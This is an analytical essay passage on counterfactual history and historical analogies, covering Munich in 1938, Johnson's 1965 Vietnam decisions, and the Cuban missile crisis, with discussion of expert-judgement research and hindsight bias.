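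All this would have mattered only if France had attacked. HistoryNet argues that Britain and France could not have struck a decisive blow against Germany at any time from 1936 to 1939, and French doctrine called for slow, methodical advances after a long build-up. The sixth criterion is useful here because the argument can be checked against what France did soon afterwards. In September 1939, with most of the German army in Poland, the French advanced a few miles into the Saarland, then withdrew. Generals who did so little for Poland would probably not have done much more for Czechoslovakia a year earlier. The Czechs might have held out longer than the Poles did, but they would have fought largely alone.

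The diplomatic balance is harder to judge. In 1938 the Soviet Union had a treaty obliging it to help Czechoslovakia if France did, but it shared no border with Czechoslovakia and had no agreed route through Poland or Romania. By the end of August 1939 it had a pact with Hitler. On the other hand, Canada, Australia and South Africa were reluctant to fight for the Sudetenland in 1938 but joined the war in 1939, and British opinion was far more united after German troops entered Prague. These differences raise a problem of cotenability, because someone who imagines Britain at war in October 1938 can't also assume it would have the allies and public support it had in September 1939.

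On balance, the case for 1938 looks a little stronger, mainly because the war that began in 1939 went so badly. France fell in six weeks in 1940, and it is hard to see how an earlier war could have gone much worse for it. But that judgement covers only the first year or so of fighting. Levy's rule on short chains implies that nobody should have much confidence in an account of how a war begun in 1938 would have ended.

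### Would Hitler have backed down?

Churchill's claim that nobody need have fired a shot assumes that a threat would have been enough to stop Hitler. This is the theory of deterrence, which applies to a leader who would rather give up a prize than fight a major war for it. In November 1937, Hitler told his generals and his foreign minister that Germany had to fight its war for living space by 1943. The New York Review of Books adds that he found their response unenthusiastic and replaced his foreign minister and two top generals early in 1938.

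Three episodes from the period give conflicting evidence about how Hitler would have responded to resistance. In May 1938, after false reports of German troop movements, the Czechs called up reservists, Britain and France issued warnings, and newspapers reported that Hitler had backed down. Within days he signed a directive stating his unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia. In September he gave up his planned war after the British fleet mobilised, but Britain and France were also offering him almost everything he had asked for. In August 1939 he postponed the attack on Poland when Britain signed a formal alliance with the Poles and Mussolini declined to join in, but he attacked a week later.

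Britain did try firmness in 1939, and it failed. Defenders of the Munich lesson reply that it failed because of Munich. According to notes of a meeting that August, Hitler told his commanders that their enemies were little worms, whom he had seen at Munich. The objection is fair, because he might have taken a warning more seriously from a government that had never given way. His pact with Stalin also made war look safer to him than it had a year before. The failure in 1939 is therefore only weak evidence that a threat would have failed in 1938.

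Statistical evidence doesn't settle the question either. In a 1988 book, Paul Huth counted 58 attempts between 1885 and 1984 to protect an ally by threatening its attacker, and classed 34 as successes. Huth also found that success depended on the forces a defender could deploy quickly, not on its strength in a long war. That finding is a reason to doubt that a British threat would have protected Czechoslovakia, since Britain's strengths were its navy and its money. But other scholars re-examined a closely related set of cases and thought that most were not attempts at deterrence. Virmajoki argues that if we threw out every theory of politics with contested statistical support, we would have to give up counterfactual reasoning altogether.

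Even if a warning had worked, it might not have worked for long. Richard Ned Lebow argues that without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, there would probably have been no world war, because growing Russian power would have forced Germany on to the defensive by 1917. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and had even more reason to fight first. A Hitler who had backed down in October 1938 would still have had his timetable. But he would have faced a Britain with another year of rearmament and a Czechoslovakia that had kept its fortifications, so even a postponement would have been better than Munich.

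### The officers' plot

A group of German officers and officials planned to seize Hitler if he ordered the attack on Czechoslovakia. They included Franz Halder, the new chief of the army's general staff, Hans Oster of military intelligence, and Erwin von Witzleben, who commanded the Berlin military district. In August they sent Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin to London to ask for a firm public stand. Chamberlain wrote that Kleist reminded him of the Jacobites, the exiled supporters of the deposed James II, and that one should discount much of what Kleist said. The plot collapsed on 28 September, when Hitler agreed to the Munich conference.

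The plot was real, but much of what we know about how close it came to action comes from survivors who spoke after the war, when a record of resistance was an advantage. For the plot to succeed, Hitler had to order the attack, Halder had to give the signal, Witzleben's men had to capture Hitler, and the rest of the army had to accept the result. If each step had a 70 per cent chance (an invented and probably generous figure), the whole plan had a 24 per cent chance. Levy warns that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step in a long chain leading to it seems likely.

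The same officers' later actions are a better guide than their words. In November 1939, when Britain and France were already at war with Germany, Halder was again considering a coup to prevent an attack in the west. After Hitler raged at the army's commander about defeatism among the generals, Halder feared that Hitler had discovered the plot, so he abandoned it.

The conspirators were waiting for Hitler to order an attack, so if he had backed down, there would have been no coup. People who defend resistance sometimes cite both the plot and Hitler's supposed readiness to back down, as though each made the case stronger. A critic of Chamberlain can add up the chances of the two outcomes, but they could not both have happened.

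### What remains of the lesson

On this evidence, the claim that a firm stand would have prevented the war is weak, though not refuted. It depends on either Hitler being frightened out of a war he wanted or a coup by men who lost their nerve a year later. The claim that Britain should have fought in 1938 is better supported, but it doesn't imply an easy victory, so it doesn't help a politician who cites Munich to show that toughness requires little sacrifice.

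The remaining lesson is mostly about timing. When war is likely whatever a government does, it should ask which side will gain more from a delay, and count what it hands over as well as what it builds. British planners were quite good at counting their own future aircraft, but they gave less weight to about 35 Czech divisions and to what Germany would do with their equipment. This lesson applies only when the other side is set on war, which the counterfactual assumes, so it doesn't support a general rule against concessions.

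### Can anyone check a counterfactual?

Many historians think counterfactual reasoning is worthless. E. H. Carr called counterfactuals parlour games, and Michael Oakeshott described them as "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history". More recently, Richard Evans has complained that they are full of wishful thinking. Levy, who collects these objections, reduces Carr's to three complaints: authors choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what comes next, and arrive at the conclusion they wanted. All of these objections rest on a logical point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, that no one can test a counterfactual directly.

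Defenders of counterfactuals usually reply that historians can't avoid them. In a Hoover Institution discussion, the historian Stephen Kotkin said that all causal explanations are counterfactual by definition, and offered "Hitler caused World War II" as an example that a roomful of historians would accept. Anyone who accepts it believes that without Hitler there would have been no such war. Kotkin's argument is a good answer to historians who want causes without counterfactuals, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a sound counterfactual from an unsound one.

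Counterfactual claims have to be checked indirectly. The French army's conduct in September 1939, for example, is evidence of how it might have acted in October 1938. Levy's best example of the value of such work is Frank Harvey's study of whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq had he won the American election of 2000. Harvey examined the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, the state of American intelligence and the pressure of public opinion, and concluded that Gore probably would have. Others dispute this, but few people arguing about George W. Bush's responsibility for the war had considered the views of Gore's advisers relevant evidence.

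Indirect checks are only as good as the theories that connect them with the imagined case, and Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could foster its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki does not see this as a problem and would describe the possible pasts that each theory allows. That may be enough for a philosopher, but a prime minister deciding whether to fight needs to know which theory to trust.

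### How experts judge what might have been

In 2001 Tetlock and Lebow published experiments on how specialists make these judgements. In the first, they asked experts on international politics how strongly they believed in general laws, such as the tendency of states to unite against a would-be dominant power, or the power of nuclear weapons to deter war. They then presented close calls, such as Germany nearly winning a world war or the Cold War nearly turning hot. The more strongly the experts believed in the relevant law, the more readily they dismissed the close call. This pattern was strongest among those who disliked ambiguity and preferred definite answers.

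The second experiment concerned the Cuban missile crisis. Experts estimated, for successive days, how likely the crisis was to end peacefully and how likely it was to end in violence. Some considered violent endings as a single group. Others first had to break them down by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean, whether more than a hundred people died, and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The total probability of a violent ending should be the same either way, but the experts who broke the endings down gave a higher total. Estimates rose most among the more open-minded experts, who had been more willing to accept close calls. A third experiment, in which specialists considered whether the West might never have come to dominate the world, gave a similar result.

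So experts with a strong theory dismissed alternatives too quickly, while those without one could be persuaded that too many were plausible. Anyone who has just read several pages on the German officers' plot should probably lower their estimate of its chances.

Not thinking about alternatives at all carries the opposite danger. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about one in three. Those who read the same account but were also told that the British won put it at more than half. In another study that year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to predict the results of President Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later to recall their predictions. For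 events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher odds than they actually had.

Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff warned that it leads people to second-guess historical actors unfairly. Any fallible decision system produces two kinds of error, and he pointed out that people outraged by welfare cheats forget the eligible applicants whom the same system turns away. Record's remark that Munich might have been a footnote is a reminder that Chamberlain's critics also know what happened next. Churchill's warnings in 1938 can't have been hindsight, but hindsight may have influenced his later statement that no war had ever been easier to prevent. Levy notes that considering other ways events might have gone can reduce the bias somewhat, though Tetlock and Lebow's results suggest that it is easy to overdo this.

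Researchers have tested who is good at counterfactuals by holding forecasting tournaments in simulated worlds, including the strategy game *Civilization V*. The organisers can change one condition, replay the history many times and see how often the result changes. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, say that this work has reinforced an earlier finding about real events, that the best forecasters can give surprisingly accurate probabilities, but they give no scores. Games also have fixed rules that players can learn, unlike the diplomacy of the 1930s.

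For real history, the researchers propose the more modest measure of how much a change to the past would alter an analyst's view of the present and future. They sorted American opinion on China into four schools and used interviews and published writing to estimate how each would revise its forecasts under four different pasts. Most of the revisions were small. In one of these pasts, Washington had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences. Even for the school most worried about China, this lowered the estimated chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years only from 39 to 32 per cent. These figures are the researchers' estimates of what other people believe, so they aren't evidence of what would really have happened, but they can show that a supposed turning point matters less to someone's forecasts than the argument over it would suggest.

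## Vietnam in 1965: Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Politicians use historical analogies so often in speeches that it is hard to tell whether the analogies affect what governments do. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992), the fullest attempt to find out, examines the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send an army to the South. It draws on newly declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, and concludes that comparisons with Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu can account for President Lyndon Johnson's choices.

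Dien Bien Phu is the least familiar of the three. France had ruled Vietnam as a colony, and from 1946 it fought the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement. In May 1954 the Viet Minh captured the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley in the north-west, after a siege of nearly two months. A conference at Geneva that summer divided the country. Ho Chi Minh's communists took the North, and an anti-communist government that soon depended on American money took the South. By 1965 the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas whom the North supplied and directed, were close to winning the South.

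### The choices in front of Johnson

In November 1964 a group of officials under William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, set out three options. The United States could go on advising and supplying South Vietnam, with occasional reprisals. It could bomb North Vietnam heavily and quickly until Hanoi gave in. Or it could bomb gradually, starting with minor targets, while offering to talk.

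Johnson hesitated over the winter. On 27 January McGeorge Bundy, William's brother and the national security adviser, pressed him to decide. Bundy (1965) wrote in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that he and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, could not carry out their instructions in silence and "let you think we see real hope in them". They wanted Johnson either to use force against the North or to negotiate for whatever he could save, and they preferred force.

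Johnson chose gradual bombing. The campaign, Rolling Thunder, began in early March, and that month two battalions of Marines landed at Da Nang to defend an air base that supported it. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, they were the first American ground combat troops committed to the Asian mainland since the Korean War.

The bombing did not stop the Viet Cong, and by July the question was how many Americans should fight on the ground. McNamara (1965), in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, described three courses: withdraw on the best terms available, hold on with about 75,000 troops while the position probably grew weaker, or expand the war substantially. He recommended the third and wanted to call up 235,000 reservists to support it. On 27 July Johnson gave the National Security Council a longer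 list of five:

1. Bring the North to its knees with massive air power, including the heavy bombers of the Strategic Air Command.
2. Leave.
3. Stay at the current level and accept further losses.
4. Ask Congress for billions of dollars and the reserves, and declare a state of emergency.
5. Give the commanders the men they said they needed, without the emergency or the reserves.

Johnson chose the fifth option. The next day he announced that the force would grow to 125,000, with more to follow. According to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, he authorised 44 battalions that month.

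An explanation of this decision has to cover both why Johnson chose to fight rather than leave and why he chose one way of fighting over others that his advisers thought just as practical.

### Six tasks, and how Korea performed them

Khong argues that an analogy can help a policymaker in six ways. It can help define the situation, assess the stakes and suggest a prescription, and then help judge each option's chances of success, morality and dangers.

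An official who saw Vietnam as another Korea had an answer to all six questions. The situation was an attack on a non-communist South by a communist North backed by Moscow and Beijing, not a civil war. The stakes were high because an unpunished attack would encourage others. The prescription was to send American troops. They would probably succeed, since they had saved South Korea, and they would be in the right, since they were defending a victim of aggression. The danger was that China would intervene, as it had in Korea in late 1950 when American forces advanced towards its border.

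That last answer limited the war. McNamara predicted in July that China would probably not send regular ground forces as long as nobody invaded North Vietnam or attacked Chinese territory from the air. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to bomb a list of 94 targets in the North quickly, but President Johnson approved targets a few at a time and kept the bombers away from the Chinese border. When the army's chief of staff, General Harold Johnson, told him on 22 July that China would stay out, the president answered that MacArthur hadn't thought the Chinese would come in either. General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, had assured Truman that China would stay out of that war a few weeks before it entered. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, also had reason to remember the mistake, because he had run Far Eastern affairs at the State Department at the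 time.

Korea gave officials reasons to reject both the least and the most aggressive of Johnson's options. Anyone who expected to repeat the rescue of South Korea would not want to withdraw or stay at 75,000 men, and anyone who remembered the Chinese attack would not want to invade North Vietnam or send in the heavy bombers. This is why Khong gives Korea the most weight of the three analogies. A general wish to contain communism can explain why Johnson fought, but it fits the harsher options at least as well as the one he picked.

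The Korean comparison explains the choice between the last two options less well. Truman called up reservists in 1950 and declared a national emergency that December. An official following only the Korean example would have sided with McNamara, but Johnson refused. He told the council that going all out would let Hanoi ask China and the Soviet Union for more help. That reason fits the fear of another Chinese intervention, but refusing also spared him a fight in Congress.

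The Korean analogy encouraged caution about China, which looks sound in retrospect. Between 1965 and 1969 China sent more than 300,000 troops to North Vietnam in rotation, mostly engineers, railway crews and anti-aircraft gunners, but no infantry to fight the Americans in the South. Beijing had let Washington know that it would send infantry to fight if the North were invaded.

There were much weaker grounds for expecting success, as George Ball, the under secretary of state, had pointed out in a memorandum of October 1964. Ball wrote that in Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and more than 50,000 allied troops besides the South Koreans. South Korea's government was stable and its people came fresh to the fighting, whereas Saigon was in chaos and the Vietnamese had been at war for almost twenty years. The Korean War also began with 100,000 men crossing a recognised border,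 while Vietnam had only "slow infiltration".

The border matters most here because it helped cause the Korean result. Once the front in Korea had settled, an army could hold a line from sea to sea, and the South behind it was fairly safe. South Vietnam had hundreds of miles of jungle frontier with Laos and Cambodia, and much of the enemy was already living in its villages. William Bundy responded with a 42-page paper that did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

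### Munich and the price of leaving

Officials who compared Vietnam with Munich were mostly talking about the stakes. At the White House meeting of 21 July, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, said that the threat of a third world war was greater if the United States stayed out. His next words, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, were "Similarity to our indolence at Munich." Rusk made the same argument without mentioning Munich. If the communist world found that America would not see its commitments through, he said, "I don't know where they will stay their hand."

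The Munich comparison weakened Ball's warning about casualties, because almost any sacrifice to keep Saigon would be justified if losing it led to a world war. It didn't help decide whether to send 100,000 men or 500,000, or whether to bomb Hanoi, and someone who took it literally might have wanted to use the Strategic Air Command.

Munich was also a poor match because North Vietnam lacked the power that made Germany so dangerous in 1938, which was the ability to turn a concession into the conquest of Europe. Lodge's argument therefore held only if China or the Soviet Union took Hitler's place, and by 1965 those two were openly quarrelling. When Saigon fell in April 1975, communists also took Cambodia and Laos that year, but they did not take Thailand, Malaysia or Indonesia, and no wider war with the great powers followed. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, believed that the American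 stand had given those countries time to grow stronger. If he was right, leaving in 1965 might have done more harm than leaving ten years later did, though still far less than a world war.

The 1954 crisis at Dien Bien Phu suggests that the Munich analogy alone did not push presidents into Vietnam. In April, with the French surrounded there, President Eisenhower wrote privately to Churchill that the democracies had failed to stop Hirohito, Mussolini and Hitler because they had not acted together in time. Churchill declined to join an intervention, congressional leaders would not support one without allies, and Eisenhower let the garrison fall.

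### Ball and the French precedent

In a later interview, Ball traced his doubts about Vietnam to his work as a lawyer for French clients at the time of Dien Bien Phu, before he joined the government. He recalled warning President Kennedy that committing troops would lead to having 300,000 men in the jungle within five years. Kennedy told him he was "crazier than hell".

His reading of 1954 led him to different answers to the same six questions. He saw the war as a struggle among Vietnamese in which a foreign army was the intruder. The United States risked limited losses by leaving and unlimited losses by staying. A Western army would probably fail, as the French had. Its presence would also make the Saigon government look like a colonial puppet, which weakened the moral case for fighting. The danger was a long war that grew with each attempt to end it. He concluded that the United States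 should withdraw.

In *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*, a plan circulated at the end of June 1965 and reprinted by Teaching American History, Ball wanted Johnson to rule out ground combat and demand that Saigon form a broadly based civilian government within a month. Ball thought Saigon would almost certainly fail, which would give Washington a reason to cut its aid and leave. He called South Vietnam "a country with an army and no government". About two days later, in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) warned that heavy casualties would begin "a well-nigh irreversible process", because the United States could then not stop short of its full aims without humiliation.

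McGeorge Bundy had already sent Johnson a rebuttal. His memorandum of 30 June, printed in full in Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965), is a rare example of an official setting a source case and a target case side by side before a decision. He argued that France had been a colonial power trying to restore its rule. Its public hated the war, its cabinets kept falling, and its parliament would not let conscripts serve in Vietnam. The United States had come at Saigon's request and was, in general, politically united. In a Harris poll that week, 62 per cent of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis. Bundy concluded that the similarities were superficial.

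These were real differences, but most of them concerned politics in Paris and Washington. Ball's claim was about whether a foreign army could beat guerrillas who had the population's help, and on that question Bundy's own figures were not reassuring. The French side had about 470,000 men against 350,000 Viet Minh, or 1.3 to one. The Americans and South Vietnamese had 320,000 against as many as 194,000 Viet Cong, or about 1.6 to one. McNamara referred that summer to a traditional rule that a government needs ten men for each guerrilla. He hoped it would not apply, because the war seemed to be turning into a conventional one in which the enemy was easier to find. Bundy also mentioned a North Vietnamese army of over 300,000 in the background, which together with the Viet Cong would have outnumbered the Americans and South Vietnamese if it had come south in strength.

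The political differences could also shrink over time, since French voters had turned against their war after years of casualties. Bundy was comparing the end of the French war with the beginning of the American one, as he partly admitted when he wrote that neither side's power had been "fully engaged as yet".

On 21 July Ball made his case in person, asking whether the Viet Cong might avoid big battles, as the Viet Minh had with the French. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere. In the afternoon session Ball said that the United States could not win. Johnson asked whether other countries wouldn't call Uncle Sam a paper tiger for breaking the word of three presidents. Ball replied that it would be a worse blow if the mightiest power in the world could not defeat guerrillas.

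Ball also drew on Korea, showing Johnson a chart of casualties and public opinion during that war. Support had settled at about half, and Ball warned that a long war in Vietnam would bring growing pressure to strike at the North. The political scientist John Mueller later found that in both Korea and Vietnam, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. In January 1966, when Johnson was deciding whether to end a pause in the bombing, Ball cited Korea again in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, arguing that sustained bombing would more than likely lead to war with China. The bombing resumed, but China sent no infantry and war with China did not follow.

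Ball lost the argument partly because he admitted to the meeting that South Vietnam would come under Hanoi's control after an American withdrawal, which was his alternative. Six years later, Johnson wrote in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)* that everyone in the room had shared Ball's anxieties, but most were more worried about what would follow from "our pulling out and coming home".

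### Did the comparisons guide the decision or dress it up?

Khong offered three kinds of evidence against the sceptical view, common among historians and political scientists, that leaders use analogies only to justify their choices. First, officials made these comparisons in secret meetings and memoranda, where they had no public to impress, and by his count they used Korea most. Second, they kept to the same comparisons for years, whereas people looking only for justifications might be expected to change them to suit the audience. Third, the lessons officials drew from Korea fit the option Johnson chose better than they fit the more and less forceful alternatives.

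Officials' private use of analogies is weaker evidence than it first appears, because officials also try to persuade each other. Lodge mentioned Munich near the end of a long discussion that had already gone against Ball. Johnson may not have been deliberating at all. On 17 July, four days before the meeting, Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance cabled McNamara in Saigon that the president intended to go ahead with the large deployment. The political scientist Larry Berman argued in 1982 that Johnson held the July meetings largely to build agreement behind a decision he had already made. Officials also dropped analogies when they became inconvenient. When Johnson asked Ball whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving Korea, McGeorge Bundy cut in to say that the two were "not analogous".

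Consistency is ambiguous as well. Someone who wants the same policy for five years will probably go on needing the same justification.

In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (1995), Andrew Taylor and John Rourke tested the sceptical view on the US Congress. They studied the debate of January 1991 on whether to authorise war against Iraq, in which members cited both Munich and Vietnam. They found that party and ideology explained members' positions, and concluded that members used the analogies to justify those positions. The House vote supports their conclusion. Republicans backed the war by 164 to 3 and Democrats opposed it by 179 to 86, although members of both parties had lived through the same events. If members' most vivid memories had decided their votes, the House should have split more by age.

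But members of Congress make floor speeches to justify their votes, and they have party leaders to follow. A president choosing among five options with a secret file is in a different position. Taylor and Rourke showed that the diagnostic account doesn't fit legislators speaking in public, but their finding doesn't settle whether it fits decisions made in the White House.

The main rivals to analogy as an explanation of Johnson's decisions on Vietnam are containment and domestic politics. Gurtov (2010), in *From Korea to Vietnam*, treats the two wars as products of one American global strategy centred on China. On that view, Vietnam looked like Korea because the same policy had produced both wars, and officials would have intervened in Vietnam even if nobody had mentioned Korea. They certainly didn't need an analogy to conclude that they should intervene. *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives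 in South Vietnam*, a policy statement from March 1964, sets out the stakes geographically, listing the countries that would fall or weaken if the South were lost, from Laos to Japan.

Prestige mattered too. In March 1965 John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest aides, gave rough weights to American aims: 70 per cent to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent to keeping the South out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to giving its people a better life. The weights appear in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*.

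Francis Bator, who worked on Johnson's national security staff, is the best witness for the domestic explanation. In *No Good Choices* (2008) he argued that Johnson believed either withdrawal or an open debate about a big war would wreck his social programme. The programme was at its height in the summer of 1965. Johnson signed the law creating Medicare two days after announcing the new troops, and the Voting Rights Act a week after that. The domestic explanation accounts for his refusal to call up the reserves, which the Korean analogy does not.

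Johnson's fear of the political right also rested on an analogy. He told his biographer Doris Kearns that Truman had lost his effectiveness when the communists took China in 1949, and that losing Vietnam would be worse. His vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, saw the political risks differently. He wrote to Johnson in February 1965 that, after their landslide election, this was the year when getting out carried the least political risk. Johnson shut him out of Vietnam discussions for months. Domestic politics therefore did not clearly favour war.

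The historian Fredrik Logevall raised a different difficulty in *Choosing War* (1999): the leading officials were pessimistic. If they had learned from Korea to expect success, they should have been more hopeful. In his proposal for sustained bombing, excerpted in the historian KC Johnson's *Vietnam & the Cold War (1965-1968)*, McGeorge Bundy put the odds of success somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent and argued that the policy would be worth it even if it failed. In July he also listed objections that critics would raise, including that "we are now doing what MacArthur and others have warned us about" (*Bundys analysis July 1965*). Many American officers had come home from Korea convinced that the country should never fight another land war in Asia. The Korean War was therefore the source of both this lesson and the lesson that troops could save the South.

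Some kinds of evidence could distinguish between the two views. An analogy is more likely to be diagnostic if a leader used it before settling on a policy, if it led to a conclusion the leader did not want, or if colleagues with the same political interests but different experience reached different conclusions. The same is true if it produced a specific mistake or precaution that other motives would not. Ball's colleagues ignored a good rebuttal, but that does not favor either view, since people may ignore a rebuttal because they sincerely believe in the analogy or because they are using it only for show.

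The fear of China does well on these tests. On 27 May 1964, more than a year before the July decision, Johnson told McGeorge Bundy on the telephone that it looked as though they were getting into another Korea, and that it worried the hell out of him. He expected the Chinese to come in and did not think Vietnam was worth fighting for. The Johnson Library released the recording in 1997, five years after Khong's book. Johnson was not trying to win support for a policy in that call, and people who wanted to win faster criticized him for years over the limits he later put on the bombing. Ball and Rusk also fit, since they served the same president in the same department and differed mainly in which war they had seen up close.

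The same recording counts against the rest of the Korean explanation. Johnson mentioned Korea as a reason for dread and said nothing about a successful rescue. On the same day he asked Senator Richard Russell whether Congress wouldn't impeach a president who pulled out of Vietnam. Korea probably shaped how Johnson fought, but his decision not to leave had so many causes, including prestige, containment and the memory of 1949, that it might well have been the same if no one had thought of Korea or Munich. In the documents from 1965, officials seem to have used Munich more to end arguments than to work anything out.

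### Vietnam becomes the comparison

American forces in Vietnam passed half a million in 1968, and more than 58,000 Americans died in the war. Vietnam later became an analogy itself. Record considers Munich and Vietnam perhaps the two most influential analogies in later American decisions about using force. The Virginia Quarterly Review reports that people invoked Vietnam in every foreign policy debate from the Angolan crisis of 1975 to the Persian Gulf in 1987, often drawing contradictory lessons.

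The first of those debates came within eight months of the fall of Saigon. President Gerald Ford was secretly arming two factions in Angola's civil war, and in December 1975 the Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off the money. Nobody had proposed sending American troops, but opponents feared that aid would lead to advisers and advisers to an army, as had happened in Vietnam. In the 1980s the same fear led the Reagan administration to limit its military trainers in El Salvador to 55. The Salvadoran government survived and signed a peace agreement with the rebels in 1992, which suggests that aid need not grow into a war if its limits are set in advance.

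The lesson people drew from Vietnam depended on what they thought had gone wrong. Those who agreed with Ball held that the United States should not have gone in. Many officers thought it had gone in without a clear aim or full public support. In November 1984, a year after a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, turned the officers' view into six conditions for using troops. They included a vital interest, clear objectives, an intention to win and reasonable assurance of public support. Johnson could have met these conditions in 1965 only by taking Ball's advice or by making a much larger commitment than he did.

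In the autumn of 2009, as President Barack Obama decided whether to send more troops to Afghanistan, his officials were reading two rival books about Vietnam. Gordon Goldstein's *Lessons in Disaster* examines McGeorge Bundy's mistakes. Lewis Sorley's *A Better War* argues that the army had found a winning method after 1968 and that Congress wasted it. That December Obama announced 30,000 more troops and said that the comparison with Vietnam rested on a false reading of history. Unlike in Vietnam, he said, America had 43 nations with it, did not face a broad-based popular insurgency, and had been attacked from Afghanistan in September 2001.

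Two of the three differences were about whether the war was justified and who supported it, much like those in Bundy's memorandum of June 1965. The second was relevant to whether the war could succeed. But Ball had emphasized the government in Saigon most, and the government in Kabul had a similar weakness. It depended on foreign money and air power, and many of its soldiers would not fight for it without them. South Vietnam lasted two years after the last American combat troops left, and fell to a regular army with tanks. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, before the American withdrawal was complete.

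## Cuba in 1962 and swine flu in 1976: a checklist for comparisons

In 1965 McGeorge Bundy listed the differences between the French and American wars in Vietnam with some care, but still missed Ball's point. Two Harvard professors, Ernest May and Richard Neustadt, later tried to work out a better routine. May had been complaining since 1973 that policymakers use history badly, and Neustadt was a political scientist who had advised Truman, Kennedy and Johnson. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986), which grew out of a course for mid-career officials, offers a few questions to ask before acting on a comparison. Their model of good practice is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and one of their warnings is the American attempt to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu in 1976.

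### Pearl Harbor and the air strike on Cuba

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He called together a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, and secretly taped most of their White House meetings. By the end of the first morning he was saying the United States would certainly take the missiles out.

His brother Robert, the attorney general, wrote in a note that day that he now knew how Hideki Tojo, Japan's prime minister in 1941, had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. George Ball made the same comparison that evening, and on 18 October he said a strike without warning was conduct one might expect of the Soviet Union. The next day Robert Kennedy told the group a sneak attack was not in the American tradition and would kill thousands of Cubans and a lot of Russians.

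Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, thought Robert Kennedy's comparison of a strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor was silly. President Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow in September not to put such missiles in Cuba, and the missiles could reach American cities. These differences mattered for the legal case. But Robert Kennedy's point was that a powerful country would be killing people without warning, as at Pearl Harbor. He was using the comparison to judge whether a strike would be right, not to predict how it would turn out, so the military differences mattered less. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, had favoured a strike and later said this argument changed his mind.

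The comparison with Pearl Harbor left bombing as an option but led advisers to consider giving a warning first, which would have let the Soviets hide the missiles or prepare to fire them. Then on 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike, told Kennedy that it would probably miss some of the known missiles. Kennedy announced a naval blockade the next evening and kept the strike in reserve. He might well have chosen the blockade for military reasons alone, but without the argument over Pearl Harbor he might have ordered the strike before hearing those reasons.

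### Hungary, Munich and the missiles in Turkey

On the first day Dean Rusk suggested that Khrushchev might be trying to provoke an attack on Cuba as cover for seizing West Berlin. He compared this to 1956, when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising while Britain and France were attacking Egypt over Suez. Kennedy repeated the point about Hungary to the Joint Chiefs on 19 October, as a reason not to bomb. The tapes therefore don't support the claim in Garzon (2023), *Book Review of Thinking Time*, that ExComm promptly dismissed both Suez and Pearl Harbor once it began to examine its analogies.

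At the same meeting General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, said that a blockade would be "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Nobody took up the comparison, though Kennedy knew the case well. His father, as ambassador in London, had supported Chamberlain, and Kennedy had written his undergraduate thesis on British policy before the war. Three days later he cited the 1930s on television in support of the blockade.

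Bundy made the sharpest correction, which concerned a more recent case. On the evening of 16 October, Kennedy wondered aloud why Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba. He said it was as if the United States had suddenly put a lot of missiles in Turkey, and that would be "goddamn dangerous". Bundy answered, "Well, we did, Mr. President." Eleven days later, Kennedy secretly promised to remove the missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement.

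Garzon's account of how ExComm studied its opponent is more convincing. Kennedy tried to see the crisis from Khrushchev's position, based on what Khrushchev had said and done before. His advisers also considered the Soviet military's habits, and reasoned that it was too secretive to let Americans board its ships and would probably accept the blockade.

### What Kennedy took from 1914

Earlier that year Kennedy had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began. In Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, the president says he will not follow a course that would let anyone write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. The memoir came out in 1969, after both brothers were dead, and the president's former speechwriter had edited it. But Kennedy was already recommending Tuchman's book before the crisis, and he liked to tell its story of a German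 chancellor who, when asked how the war had happened, replied, "Ah, if only one knew."

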